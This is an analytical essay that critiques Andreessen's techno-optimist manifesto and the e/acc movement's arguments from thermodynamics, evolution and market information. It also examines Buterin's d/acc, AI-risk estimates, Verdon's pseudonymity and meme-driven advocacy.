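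None of this proves that a delay is worthwhile. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, a delay can save at most 8,000 lives on average, and Andreessen easily wins the argument. If the chance is 5 percent, a delay only has to remove one four-hundredth of that risk to be worthwhile. He could also reply that a delay wouldn't reduce the risk at all, or would increase it by letting less careful developers take the lead. People who want to slow AI down need to answer that. But anyone who accuses them of murder should first have some idea of how large the risk is and how a delay would change it, and the manifesto contains no estimate of either.

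### The defense that it is only a creed

Perhaps the manifesto shouldn't be judged as a research paper, since a manifesto tells people what its author stands for and invites them to join. Noah Smith liked this one for its mood, because he wanted an "uncompromising blast" of enthusiasm after the gloom of the 2010s. Even Andreessen's earlier essay, from June, drew a similar defense. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a detailed reply to it, one of Patel's readers wrote that he had mistaken Andreessen's goal and was "playing rational checkers".

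The defense works for part of the manifesto. "We believe in ambition" and "We believe in adventure" express values, which don't need citations. Andreessen seems to have modeled the manifesto on the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's Futurist manifesto of 1909, which he paraphrases at one point, and a poet's claim that beauty exists only in struggle doesn't need data. But Andreessen also makes claims about wages, carbon emissions and preventable deaths, which are true or false whatever the genre.

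Other famous manifestos do argue for their claims, though readers may find the arguments unconvincing. The American Declaration of Independence starts from truths it calls self-evident, then presents a long list of grievances against the king as facts for the world to judge. Marx and Engels spend much of the second part of the *Communist Manifesto* answering objections to abolishing private property.

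Andreessen doesn't claim the exemption for himself, either. He writes that he believes in "the actual Scientific Method", cites what Nordhaus "has shown", and says that 300 years of history "prove" that technology raises wages. His firm hasn't claimed it for him. When it reposted a podcast about the manifesto by its two founders, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), on 1 January 2026, it described the manifesto as "arguing" that technology can be a force for growth, progress and abundance.

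He also insists that techno-optimism is a material philosophy, not a political one, and that its adherents are not utopians. David Meyer (2023) rejects both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is hard to disagree with, because the manifesto lists socialism among its enemies and proposes to drive intelligence and energy "both to infinity".

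If the manifesto is simply a creed, as its defenders say, it may encourage people who already share Andreessen's outlook, but it gives an undecided reader no reason to think that the risk from AI is small. Admirers who excuse him from giving reasons can't reasonably also cite him as having answered the people who warn about that risk.

### The June essay and its critics

Andreessen can argue for his views. In "Why AI Will Save the World", which he published four months before the manifesto, he gives two main reasons for thinking that AI won't kill us all.

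Andreessen argues that AI can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive and has no evolved drives. He calls the fear that it will a "category error", and adds that AI is code that people build, own, use and control.

This is a real argument, but it rules out only one source of dangerous behavior. Processes other than evolution can also make something pursue a goal. A chess program, for example, will trap its opponent's king without being alive or feeling hatred. Developers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, and one of Patel's readers pointed out that a system may acquire further goals during training. Calling AI "controlled by people" also assumes the conclusion, since the dispute is about whether people would stay in control of much more capable systems.

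Jacobs also noticed an inconsistency. Early in the essay, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate", but a few pages later he says AI is only code that doesn't want anything. He could reply that a tutor can behave compassionately without feeling compassion. That seems right, but by the same reasoning a machine could behave destructively without wanting to destroy anything.

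Another of Patel's readers made the category-error point differently, arguing that AI programs are statistical models and that being able to imagine one that escapes human control doesn't show that anyone could build it. The reader added that we don't regulate lasers in case somebody makes one that cuts through the earth's core. This is a better argument than Andreessen's because it concerns what AI will be able to do, not whether software is alive. It has weakened since 2023, because AI systems can now do many kinds of expert work that they couldn't do then. Andreessen also can't use it, because he writes in the manifesto that we are "poised for an intelligence takeoff". He expects extremely powerful AI, so he needs some other reason to think it will be safe.

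His second argument is that the fear isn't scientific. He asks what would falsify it and how we would know that we were entering a danger zone. Risk proponents should answer both questions, but he never says what observation would persuade him that people might lose control of AI. His own claim that people will always control it is at least as hard to test as the claim that they might not.

Much of Andreessen's remaining discussion of extinction concerns the motives of people who fear it. An investor at Point Nine, another venture-capital firm, objected to this in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* and said he would love to hear a compelling counterargument if Andreessen had one. He claimed that Andreessen's only comment on the issue itself was that AI is not alive. Andreessen also raised questions about falsification, but said little else about the issue.

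Patel's reply went through the June essay's claims one at a time. Against the claim that AI is safe because people build and control it, he pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl plant didn't want it to melt down. An accident requires no malice from the machine or its makers. In response to Andreessen's warning about China, he argued that if China developed AI first, much of the harm would come from its probably ignoring alignment. A reader objected that an authoritarian government has a strong motive to make AI obey it. Patel's point about accidents is stronger than his point about China, because it doesn't depend on guessing what a government will do.

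Andreessen, who had been a guest on Patel's podcast that February, blocked him on Twitter. Patel's post responds to the June essay, and commenters on the post were already mentioning the block, although some accounts describe it as a response to criticism of the manifesto.

By blocking Patel, Andreessen showed that he was unwilling to keep hearing from a critic who had addressed his claims politely and in detail. This is some evidence of how he handles disagreement, but it is fairly weak, because people block others for many reasons and nobody has a duty to debate everyone who writes about him. The block doesn't show that Patel was right or that Andreessen had no answer.

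He also answered objections elsewhere. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded a few weeks after the June essay came out, Ben Thompson generally agreed with him but pressed him to develop his arguments. In Aarthi and Sriram's podcast episode *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, he spent about seven minutes on AI as a runaway process and on the orthogonality thesis, the standard reply to his category-error argument. According to this thesis, a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. So it would be wrong to use the block alone to accuse him of dialogic irrationality, Anderson's term for repeating a claim without ever answering a public refutation.

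The manifesto is better evidence of how Andreessen treats criticism. By October he had heard the main objections, from Patel and from friendlier interviewers, and he had no length limit. He could have added a paragraph on why a machine without evolved drives would not pursue a harmful goal. Instead he repeated his conclusion from June and dropped even the arguments he had given for it then.

### Buterin's alternative

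Six weeks after the manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the blockchain Ethereum, published an essay called "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that most technologies leave people better off, that delaying them does people great harm, and that putting governments in charge often ends badly. Unlike Andreessen, he thinks AI may be an exception, and he explains why.

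Buterin also gives an estimate of the risk. Unlock Blockchain's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of AI Apocalypse* reports that he cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The median respondent put the probability of human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome at 5 to 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. (The site misreports this as the share of participants who were worried.) The survey is far from conclusive. Only about 17 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and expertise in machine learning doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction. But Buterin supplies an estimate for the premise that Andreessen leaves out, and a reader who thinks it is too high can explain what is wrong with the survey.

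Like Andreessen, he observes that later technology often fixes problems that earlier technology caused, citing smog, acid rain and the ozone layer, but he adds that this doesn't happen automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were damaging it. He also doubts that maximizing profit will always direct investment to the technologies people most need, whereas Andreessen thought Nordhaus's 2 percent figure settled that question.

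These examples may not apply to AI. People had years to notice smog and respond to it, but they might not get a second chance with a sufficiently powerful AI system. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects new technology to keep fixing the problems that technology causes. It is less serious for Buterin than for Andreessen, because Buterin already argues that AI calls for unusual caution.

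Buterin's own proposal is "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. He would speed up the technologies that help people protect themselves without handing control to a central authority, rather than speeding up everything. Unchained quotes his complaint that both accelerationists and their opponents have too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He made his name in cryptocurrency, whose main selling point is decentralization, so readers have some reason to be suspicious when he concludes that the world needs more of it. But he argues for that conclusion, and near the end of the essay he explains to several groups of likely critics, including e/acc supporters and effective altruists, how much of d/acc they could accept without giving up their own views.

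## The argument from physics to acceleration

E/acc's founders gave more of an argument than Andreessen did. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and his coauthor bayeslord try to derive the case for faster technology from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They describe the notes as "quickly put together" and don't label any premises, but their reasoning goes roughly like this:

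1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of the energy and gives it off as heat.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all cases of this tendency.
3. The universe therefore favors futures with larger and smarter civilizations, which use more energy.
4. People should help to bring about what the universe favors.
5. So people should speed up technology and markets, including AI.

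Verdon still defends most of this. In July 2026 he went through it at length in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold.

### What England's theory covers

The claim about matter and energy comes from Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who calls the tendency "dissipative adaptation". Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a large collection of particles in surroundings at a constant temperature, with a changing outside force that keeps doing work on them. Some arrangements of the particles absorb more energy from a given force than others do, much as a child on a swing picks up more energy from pushes that match the swing's rhythm. The particles then lose this energy to the surroundings as heat.

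The link to probability comes from the physicist Gavin Crooks, who showed in 1999 that the more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to run backward. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with billiard balls. Friction brings the balls to a stop and warms the cloth. For the shot to run in reverse, the atoms of the cloth would have to return all that heat to the balls at exactly the right moments.

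Perunov and his coauthors use Crooks's result to compare two states, A and B, in which a system might end up. In simplified form, they find that:

ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = entropy + accessibility + average heat − fluctuation

Each term on the right is the amount by which A exceeds B. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of the particles would count as a given state. Accessibility measures how easily the system can reach that state from its starting point. Average heat is the heat the system gives off along the way, divided by the temperature. Fluctuation reflects how much that heat varies from one route to another.

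If A and B are alike in every other respect, but forming A gives off 5 more units of heat, then A is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. So Verdon and bayeslord had a basis for writing that the universe "exponentially favors" matter that captures more energy. But they left out the other terms, which can easily outweigh the heat. Perunov and colleagues state that giving off the most heat on average does not, by itself, make an outcome likely. Some of the heat comes from particles that circle back to where they began, and that motion doesn't bring the system closer to any particular outcome.

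The formula also counts only the heat that a system gives off while a structure is forming. The e/acc argument requires structures to use more energy in the future, but a structure whose formation released a lot of heat need not do so. It need not be alive or develop into a civilization either. Perunov and colleagues suggest sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes as possible test cases for their hypothesis.

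England has been more careful with the idea than his admirers. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes his 2015 remark that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true", partly because reality is more complicated than his account. Allison Eck, who profiled England for Nautilus, reports that he avoids the word "consciousness" as too loaded. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) still described England's idea as somewhat controversial.

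He has also objected to the use of his work to argue against religion. Dan Brown's 2017 novel *Origin* has a character based on England, whose theory is supposed to undermine religion. England responded in the Wall Street Journal, and the blog Psybertron quotes the headline as "Dan Brown can't cite me to disprove God". Plumer (2017), a theologian, wrote that England regards the theory strictly as science and leaves its religious meaning to philosophers and theologians. These remarks predate e/acc and so don't address it, but Verdon and bayeslord draw the kind of lesson from England's physics that he was unwilling to draw himself.

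### From a driven system to the universe

The LessWrong essayist finds no error in England's derivation but doubts that it can support e/acc's conclusions. The theory applies to systems that keep receiving usable energy from an outside source. The Earth qualifies because it receives sunlight, but as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy. So we can't infer from the theory what the universe as a whole tends toward.

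The theory doesn't predict much even if Verdon limits it to the parts of the universe near stars. The essayist compares a patch of soil with a tree on it to a bare patch. The tree turns sunlight into sugar and eventually into heat, while bare soil turns it into heat directly, so the total heat is about the same. Plants do absorb more light than pale sand, but by that standard painting a desert black would also improve it. Mercury is lifeless, though it receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth because it is smaller but closer to the sun. Scientists still have to study a planet's chemistry to find out whether it will develop life, as they did before England's theory.

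Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, is an even worse guide. The notes praise matter that captures free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it "to more entropy". The essayist calculates that bacteria would have to double 223 times to produce as much entropy as the stars contain, and by then they would weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Throwing the bacteria's food into a black hole would produce far more entropy than feeding it to them.

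Verdon and bayeslord obviously don't want that. By the end of the notes, they instead describe civilizations as converting free energy "to utility", which is a much more attractive goal but a different one. Entropy is a physical quantity that a hurricane can produce, while utility depends on what somebody wants. England's theory is about heat and entropy, so it gives no reason to expect more utility.

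The extension to capitalism has a similar problem. Perunov and colleagues argue that their account and Darwin's coincide for systems made of things that copy themselves, which gives some support to treating life as a case of dissipative adaptation. They don't discuss companies, and companies don't succeed by giving off heat. A factory that makes the same goods with half the electricity has an advantage over its rivals. Verdon's own company promises more computation with less energy. In the Manifold interview, he says he wants civilization both to use more energy and to get more intelligence out of each unit of it. That ambition is coherent, but its goal is now to maximize intelligence.

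### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

Verdon and bayeslord also appeal to biology. They prefer competition to central control because of "Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. For organisms that copy themselves exactly, a simple version is:

increase in average fitness per generation = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

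Fitness here means the number of offspring. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish leave one descendant each and the other half leave three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the theorem predicts an increase of 0.5. This is correct, because the faster type makes up three-quarters of the next generation, which raises the average to 2.5. If every bacterium had left two descendants, there would have been no variation in fitness and the average would have stayed at 2.

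Variety helps a population adapt when it includes something better than what was already there, but the theorem doesn't support the notes' advice to encourage variety in everything. If half the bacteria in the dish where each leaves two descendants were replaced with a type that leaves only one, the variance would go up, but average fitness would fall from 2 to 1.5. Selection would then raise it back toward 2 and no further.

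Selection also uses up variety. In the first dish, the faster type eventually takes over, and improvement stops until a new mutation appears. If markets work the same way, unrestrained competition could end in a monopoly, and someone who values variety might want antitrust law. Fisher's theorem describes only the effect of natural selection, and a worsening environment can lower fitness at the same time.

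More importantly, the fact that something is fit in this sense, and so will multiply, doesn't make it good. A virus that spreads faster is fitter than its slower relatives, and a cancer cell outcompetes the healthy cells around it until the patient dies.

### From "is favored" to "ought to be helped"

Even if all of this science supported e/acc, and the universe really did tend toward larger civilizations that use more energy, Verdon and bayeslord would still need a reason for people to help. In 1740 David Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how they ought to be. Verdon and bayeslord do this in the notes when they say that one goal of e/acc is not only to acknowledge the adaptive principle but to "help its acceleration". They call this following the "will of the universe", but they put the phrase in quotation marks and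 presumably don't think the universe literally wants anything. That leaves only a tendency, and people resist natural tendencies all the time, including the tendency of infants to die young, which the LessWrong essayist points out was also natural.

The claim that larger civilizations are inevitable doesn't give people a reason to work toward them. If they will arise whatever people do, nobody needs to help. If people can prevent them, they aren't inevitable, and we need some other reason to want them. Verdon makes both claims in the Manifold interview, saying that progress is inevitable and that nobody has the power to stop it, but also that e/acc had to balance the people who fear AI because otherwise there would have been "pretty bad outcomes".

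A more charitable reading is that progress is inevitable in the long run, and people can only affect how much suffering comes first. Verdon says something close to this when he talks about avoiding "unnecessary suffering on the way there". That is a good goal, but he and his opponents disagree about whether faster AI would serve it.

Verdon makes a better argument with his slogan "accelerate or die": groups that don't adopt powerful technology will lose out to groups that do, so anyone who wants their family, ideas or country to last should accelerate. This avoids Hume's complaint because it starts from something people already want. But it only works if acceleration helps what they care about survive. Hsu asked what Verdon would say to people who don't want humans to disappear, however impressive their successors are. Verdon answered that evolution gave us a bias toward our own genes and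 that we should take a more detached view. Evolution may well explain why people care about human survival, but it presumably also explains why they enjoy progress, and Verdon doesn't treat that as a bias to overcome.

By 2026 he had put persistence at the center of his ethics. He argues that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of whether an organism will survive, so we should measure survival directly, along with the free energy a civilization captures. He ranks civilizations on the Kardashev scale, which is based on how much power they use. He prefers this to maximizing pleasure and minimizing suffering, an aim he associates with effective altruism, because he says suffering is "not even an objective thing" from a physics standpoint.

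Verdon is right that energy is easier to measure than happiness, but mass is easy to measure too, and nobody thinks a heavier civilization is a better one. Nothing in physics makes persistence good, any more than it makes pleasure good. Verdon doesn't consistently treat persistence as the highest good either. When Hsu asked him for a nightmare scenario, he described a world government that uses a single powerful AI to control everyone, and said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen". He expects such a regime to stagnate and eventually be destroyed by something like an asteroid. But if it were efficient, captured all the energy of its sun and lasted a billion years, it would do very well on his measure, and I doubt he would want to live there.

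### Would conscious machines win?

Verdon and bayeslord don't care whether future minds are biological, so it matters a great deal whether those minds would experience anything. If machines replaced humanity and felt nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy the larger civilization. Verdon and bayeslord address this worry in one sentence of the notes, writing that there is no need to fear "zombie" forms of higher intelligence because these will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones.

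They offer no evidence for this. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but has no experiences, so it would do just as well in any competition. Perhaps they mean something looser, a capable machine that works differently from a mind like ours. They could then argue that evolution gave animals consciousness because it was useful. But engineers, unlike evolution, don't have to work with nerve cells. Airplanes fly faster than birds without flapping their wings, and chess programs beat the best human players, though few people think those programs are conscious.

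The notes also describe consciousness as something that appears when intelligence passes a threshold, and they use "conscious/higher-level" as if the two words meant the same thing. If smarter systems are conscious by assumption, the claim is only that smarter systems will beat less smart ones, and the worry about zombies remains unanswered. In the Manifold interview, Verdon said that whether machines are conscious was only now becoming a serious debate, which fits poorly with his having told people four years earlier not to worry.

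### The argument that doesn't need physics

The notes contain a much better argument, which is mostly about information. They argue that governments try to steer society with crude models of what their rules will do. Governments can't observe most of what happens, and reports lose accuracy as they travel up a hierarchy. Even total surveillance wouldn't solve the problem, because officials would still have to reduce a chaotic system to a model that people can understand. And if somebody corrupts the top of the hierarchy, everything below it suffers. The notes conclude that it is better to let many people experiment and see what works.

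This resembles an argument that Friedrich Hayek made in 1945. When tin becomes scarcer, the people who use it don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and each of them economizes in whatever way suits their own circumstances, which no planner could know. Verdon and bayeslord add that the system may be too complicated to model even for someone who has all the data. A reader can accept both points and still reject the thermodynamics, because neither depends on dissipative adaptation.

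The argument supports much of what e/acc wants. Regulators who write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months will probably get many of them wrong. For example, a rule based on how much computation developers use will miss dangerous systems once someone learns to build them with less. The argument also counts against letting a government decide which uses of AI are worth pursuing.

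But trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each run a different experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong. If a failure ruins only the laboratory responsible, on average one closes and the rest can learn from it. If any failure would ruin everyone, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and running a wider variety of experiments raises it further. Prices don't help much either, because the buyer and seller of a dangerous product don't bear most of the harm. Hayek himself accepted that prices fail to capture some harms to third parties, such as factory smoke.

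Hsu put a version of this to Verdon, saying that people worried about AI would welcome as much variety as possible, provided that the risk of it going very badly for humans was as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because rare, extreme events are also where disruptive inventions come from. But drug regulators make a similar trade. They let companies test thousands of unusual compounds but stop a trial when patients start dying, which loses some good drugs without ending all innovation. Verdon would have a stronger case if he argued that nobody can tell in advance which AI experiments are dangerous, but the fact that developers couldn't tell either would be a reason for concern.

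Verdon is more persuasive about the dangers of control. To stop everyone from building advanced AI, some authority would have to watch every large collection of chips, and he thinks such an authority would attract the people least fit to run it. A permanent dictatorship is also an irreversible harm, so anyone who cares about such harms has to compare the risk of losing control of AI with the risk of giving somebody too much control over it. That comparison requires evidence about AI systems and governments, which thermodynamics doesn't provide.

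Verdon told Manifold that he used to want pure decentralization but now thinks some balance is important. He says that because so little information reaches the top, those at the top should impose only a few simple controls, much as the Federal Reserve sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He accepts that there could be "some regulation for AI", although he thinks no regulation is best until people understand the technology. The Federal Reserve comparison is good and might lead to rules that make developers pay for the damage they cause without telling them how to build anything. Waiting to regulate until people understand AI is sensible if mistakes are easy to fix, but if they aren't, that lack of understanding is at least as good a reason to develop it slowly.

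He also offers San Francisco and Berkeley as a test of the two approaches. He says San Francisco's startup founders embrace variety and get huge returns, while people in Berkeley worry about AI and try to reduce variety. The comparison doesn't clearly favor his side, because in the same interview he traces Anthropic, and to some extent OpenAI, to the Berkeley school of thought, and credits people who fear AI with starting the current boom.

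### Does expertise in physics carry over?

Verdon often presents his disagreement with AI's critics as the result of gaps in their knowledge of physics. He says they argue in "English tokens", where it is easy to hide bad assumptions, while he relies on the laws of physics. He compares people who accuse him of caring too little about humans to people who yelled at Galileo.

The idea of epistemic trespassing, which Brennan applied to the climate skeptic William Happer, comes from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for illnesses including cancer. Pauling lacked the training to judge the medical evidence, and doctors with that training disagreed with him.

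Verdon worked on quantum computing before he turned to chips, so a non-expert should probably believe him over most of his critics about Crooks's result and what England derived from it. His background gives much less support to his claims about evolution and markets, and none to the claim that people ought to maximize persistence. Galileo had observations that anyone with a good telescope could repeat, such as those of Jupiter's moons, but no comparable observation shows that capturing energy is good.

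Someone who trespasses can still be right, and skills sometimes do transfer. Jan Tinbergen took his doctorate in physics and later shared the first Nobel Prize in economics, but he spent decades learning and doing economics in between. Ballantyne also points out that many questions belong to several fields. How fast to develop AI is one of them, since it involves computer science, economics, politics and ethics. An AI researcher who predicts how governments will behave is trespassing too, as is a philosopher who predicts what neural networks will learn. Ballantyne recommends that people in this position be less confident and work with others who have the knowledge they lack.

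Verdon may be starting to do that. He says he plans to set out his framework in peer-reviewed papers with people from the circle of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist known for the "free energy principle". If the papers appear, they will expose his ideas to criticism from experts, which counts in his favor by Anderson's standards. Verdon and his coauthors will need to be careful with the term "free energy". Friston's version is a statistical quantity that, roughly, measures how badly an organism's model predicts what it senses, and his theory holds that organisms minimize it. Verdon wants civilization to capture as much thermodynamic free energy as it can. He says the two are connected, and physicists and neuroscientists can check whether he is right. Moral philosophers would need to review the claim that we ought to pursue either goal.

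## Pseudonyms and memes as means of advocacy

For e/acc's first year and a half, most people knew Verdon only as Beff Jezos, so they couldn't weigh his training in physics or know that he was starting a company that would profit if people took his advice. Many of them probably never read the notes, since e/acc spread mainly through jokes, slogans and cartoons on Twitter.

### What a missing name hides

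Some writers who withhold their legal names give readers much more information to judge them by than others do, though people often call them all anonymous. An unsigned leaflet is anonymous in the strict sense, because readers can't connect it with anything else its author has written and so can judge only the text.

A lasting pseudonym lets readers connect a piece of writing to the author's earlier work. The statistician William Gosset worked for the Guinness brewery, which didn't let employees publish under their own names, so he signed his papers "Student". Readers of his 1908 paper on small samples didn't need to know who he was, because they could check the mathematics. As he published more, "Student" acquired a reputation that he could have lost by publishing nonsense.

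Some people use a pseudonym to conceal an interest. For years John Mackey, the chief executive of Whole Foods, posted on a Yahoo message board for investors as "Rahodeb". He praised his company and disparaged Wild Oats, a competitor that Whole Foods later bought. Rahodeb had a long record too, but it didn't show that he ran Whole Foods, which was what readers most needed to know.

Beff Jezos was a lasting pseudonym that also concealed an interest, though Verdon probably didn't adopt it for that purpose.

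### How Forbes identified Verdon

Forbes published its article on 1 December 2023. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from later that month, Verdon confirms that the reporters matched him mainly by voice, comparing talks he had given under his own name with Beff Jezos's conversations on Twitter Spaces. He says they also searched securities filings and his private Facebook account and contacted his investors, who warned him that the article was coming. He then admitted to being Beff Jezos because, he says, "they had me cornered".

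Mollman (2023) writes in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* that few people had known until then that the founder of Extropic, an AI hardware company still in "stealth", ran the account. The Free Press misleadingly called Extropic a quantum computing start-up. Verdon told Fridman that he and his colleagues had left quantum computing because they were dissatisfied with its prospects, and that Extropic was building a "thermodynamic" computer instead. After the article appeared, the company announced $14.1 million in seed funding, earlier than Verdon had planned.

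Verdon also told Fridman that he wrote e/acc's manifesto with bayeslord around the time he founded the company. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, they warn that over-regulating technology slows progress, and write that working directly on the technologies for moving intelligence to non-biological hardware is one of the best ways to help civilization grow. They don't mention that one of them was setting up a company to build hardware for AI.

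Verdon says he used the account to call out maneuvers by the big AI companies that were not what they "may seem on the surface". He suspected, reasonably, that they were using fear of AI to get regulations that would keep competitors out. But he asked readers to discount other companies' statements because of their commercial motives, while withholding the information they needed to do the same with his. Andreessen signed his manifesto, so his readers could take his investments into account from the start.

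It is more likely that the same beliefs led Verdon to both the movement and the company than that he invented a philosophy to sell chips. He says he quit his job, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and spent about $100,000 on processors. But sincere people can still have a conflict of interest, and someone who has staked that much on fast AI progress will find it harder than most people to notice reasons for slowing down.

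The pseudonym also hid his credentials. According to The Free Press, he has a PhD in applied mathematics and quantum information and spent three years as a research scientist at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Readers who knew this would have had more reason to trust him on thermodynamics, though not on the ethics he derived from it.

### Are pseudonyms worth the trouble?

Verdon had worked in a part of Google where employees couldn't discuss their projects even with most colleagues. He told Fridman that watching what he said under his own name had started to limit what he thought, and that he wanted people to judge his ideas separately from his job and past achievements.

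Pseudonymous advocacy has a distinguished precedent in Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay, who defended the proposed American Constitution under the name "Publius". In the first essay, Hamilton kept his motives to himself but promised, "My arguments will be open to all, and may be judged of by all." He and Madison had attended the convention that drafted the Constitution, so they had an undisclosed interest in its success. Readers could still judge the essays because many knew something about how legislatures and governors behave.

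Most readers can't judge a theorem in statistical physics, so they have to rely partly on the author's expertise, and they can't look up the education of a pseudonymous author. Verdon's wish to have his ideas judged on their merits therefore suits his argument about central planning, which an attentive reader can follow, much better than his argument from thermodynamics.

Pseudonymous writers have more to lose when their accounts have many followers. Verdon's Beff Jezos account had about 50,000, so he would have given up something valuable by abandoning it. He recommends that young people open second accounts, where they can try out half-formed ideas in front of perhaps 20 followers. That seems like good advice for the writers, but because they lose little by being wrong, readers shouldn't put much weight on what they post there.

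Pseudonyms also make track records less informative. Suppose someone opens 32 accounts and uses them to make every possible combination of five yes-or-no predictions. One account will get all five right, and if he deletes the other 31, its owner looks like an excellent forecaster. There is no sign that anyone in e/acc did this. People can also drop failed predictions made under their own names, but others are more likely to remember those predictions.

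In *Thot Police*, a column published the day after the Forbes article, Solana argues that Forbes should not have published Verdon's name. He says that speaking openly about public health, crime and gender had come to carry serious consequences, so people with unpopular views needed pseudonyms. He also thinks a man with an early-stage company and 50,000 followers had too little influence to be worth exposing. Verdon makes the first argument too, but he undermines the second by telling Fridman that his community kept powerful people in check and that many executives "really cared what our community thought". If so, the public had some interest in knowing who was influencing those executives.

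Readers needed to know about Verdon's financial interest more than they needed his name. He could have added a sentence to the notes saying that one of the authors was starting an AI hardware company. Readers would have had to take his word for it, but people rarely invent conflicts of interest. Bayeslord, whom Forbes did not name, can still disclose any conflicts of interest under the pseudonym.

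### What Verdon did once he had a name

Verdon feared that his critics would now know where to apply pressure to silence him, but at least at first, his following grew. He had just reached 50,000 followers when Forbes contacted him, and Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, put the number at 67,100 soon after the article appeared.

He also kept talking to people who disagreed with him. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who takes AI risk seriously, was among those who questioned him on Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), released on 8 December, a week after the article. Verdon later had a long debate with Connor Leahy, one of the most outspoken people warning about AI risk. But he hadn't needed a public name to do this, since Labenz had already debated both founders on Moment of Zen while they were pseudonymous. That episode ran more than two hours, with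 about 18 minutes on the case for AI safety.

Fridman was friendlier, but he read out four proposals by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers. The researchers wanted independent auditors to have access to AI laboratories, a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, mandatory precautions once a model shows dangerous abilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon called the budget figure arbitrary and expected outside auditors to appear without a law, because customers would want proof that a product was reliable. He had already said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. These are ordinary policy positions, milder than Beff Jezos's slogans suggest.

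Fridman also raised an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that natural selection would favor AIs over humans. Verdon replied that people keep running the AIs that are useful to them, much as they bred wolves into dogs. A critic could reply that dogs never became more capable than their breeders.

He was less consistent about probabilities. He refused to estimate the chance that AI will kill most people, saying the future is too chaotic to predict. A few minutes later he said that concentrating AI in a few hands was a much likelier route to disaster than the scenarios "AI doomers" describe. He might reply that one can rank risks without putting numbers on them, but people who warn about AI risk can do that too. The inconsistency is much easier to notice in a long interview than when each half appears in a separate tweet.

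### What makes a meme spread

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976 for a piece of culture, such as a tune or a catchphrase, that spreads as people copy it from one another. On social media, copying takes one click, so small differences in appeal have large effects on how far a meme spreads.

Suppose a catchy version of a claim and a careful version each start with 1,000 readers, and each repost reaches 100 new people. If 11 readers repost the catchy version and only 9 repost the careful one, because it contains a qualification, the next audiences are 1,100 and 900. At these rates, after 20 rounds the catchy version has an audience of about 6,700 and the careful one about 120.

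This calculation doesn't depend on which version is true. Accuracy would help if readers checked claims before reposting them, and in some communities they do, but Twitter users as a whole may not do it enough. A 2018 study by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral examined about 126,000 stories spread on Twitter that fact-checkers had assessed, and found that users were 70 percent more likely to repost the false ones. The study covered news rather than ideologies, so it doesn't show that e/acc's memes are false, but it does show that popularity is a poor reason to believe something.

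Verdon has been unusually open about writing for this environment. He told Fridman that he and his allies had been engineering "high memetic fitness packets of information", and that they wanted to "sneak in deep truths within a package of humor and memes". He described Beff Jezos as a character who made Verdon's own thoughts a bit more extreme. Santiago Cortés quotes him telling Forbes that he is "just a gentle Canadian" and that the character's intensity is "what gets algorithmically amplified".

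So his followers got the version of his views that spread best, which wasn't necessarily the version he would defend. This also caused problems for e/acc. The New Atlantis reports that in March 2023 the musician Grimes, who moves in technology circles, told e/acc's founders, "You are freaking people out". She warned them that they were driving people to push for government regulation, the outcome they least wanted.

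### When the author might be joking

Verdon calls e/acc's humor "meta-irony", which leaves the audience unsure whether the speaker is serious. One of his examples is e/acc supporters' talk of thermodynamics as their god.

This style lets an author take credit for a claim without being responsible for it. The author can treat an extreme statement as a bold truth if people like it, or as a joke if someone refutes it, which makes the critic look foolish for having taken it seriously. Verdon said in an interview that it's "very hard to argue with a cartoon frog" and that this helped e/acc grow quickly in its early days. He also said in the interview that e/acc invites skepticism, but skeptics can't do much with a movement that has made itself hard to argue with.

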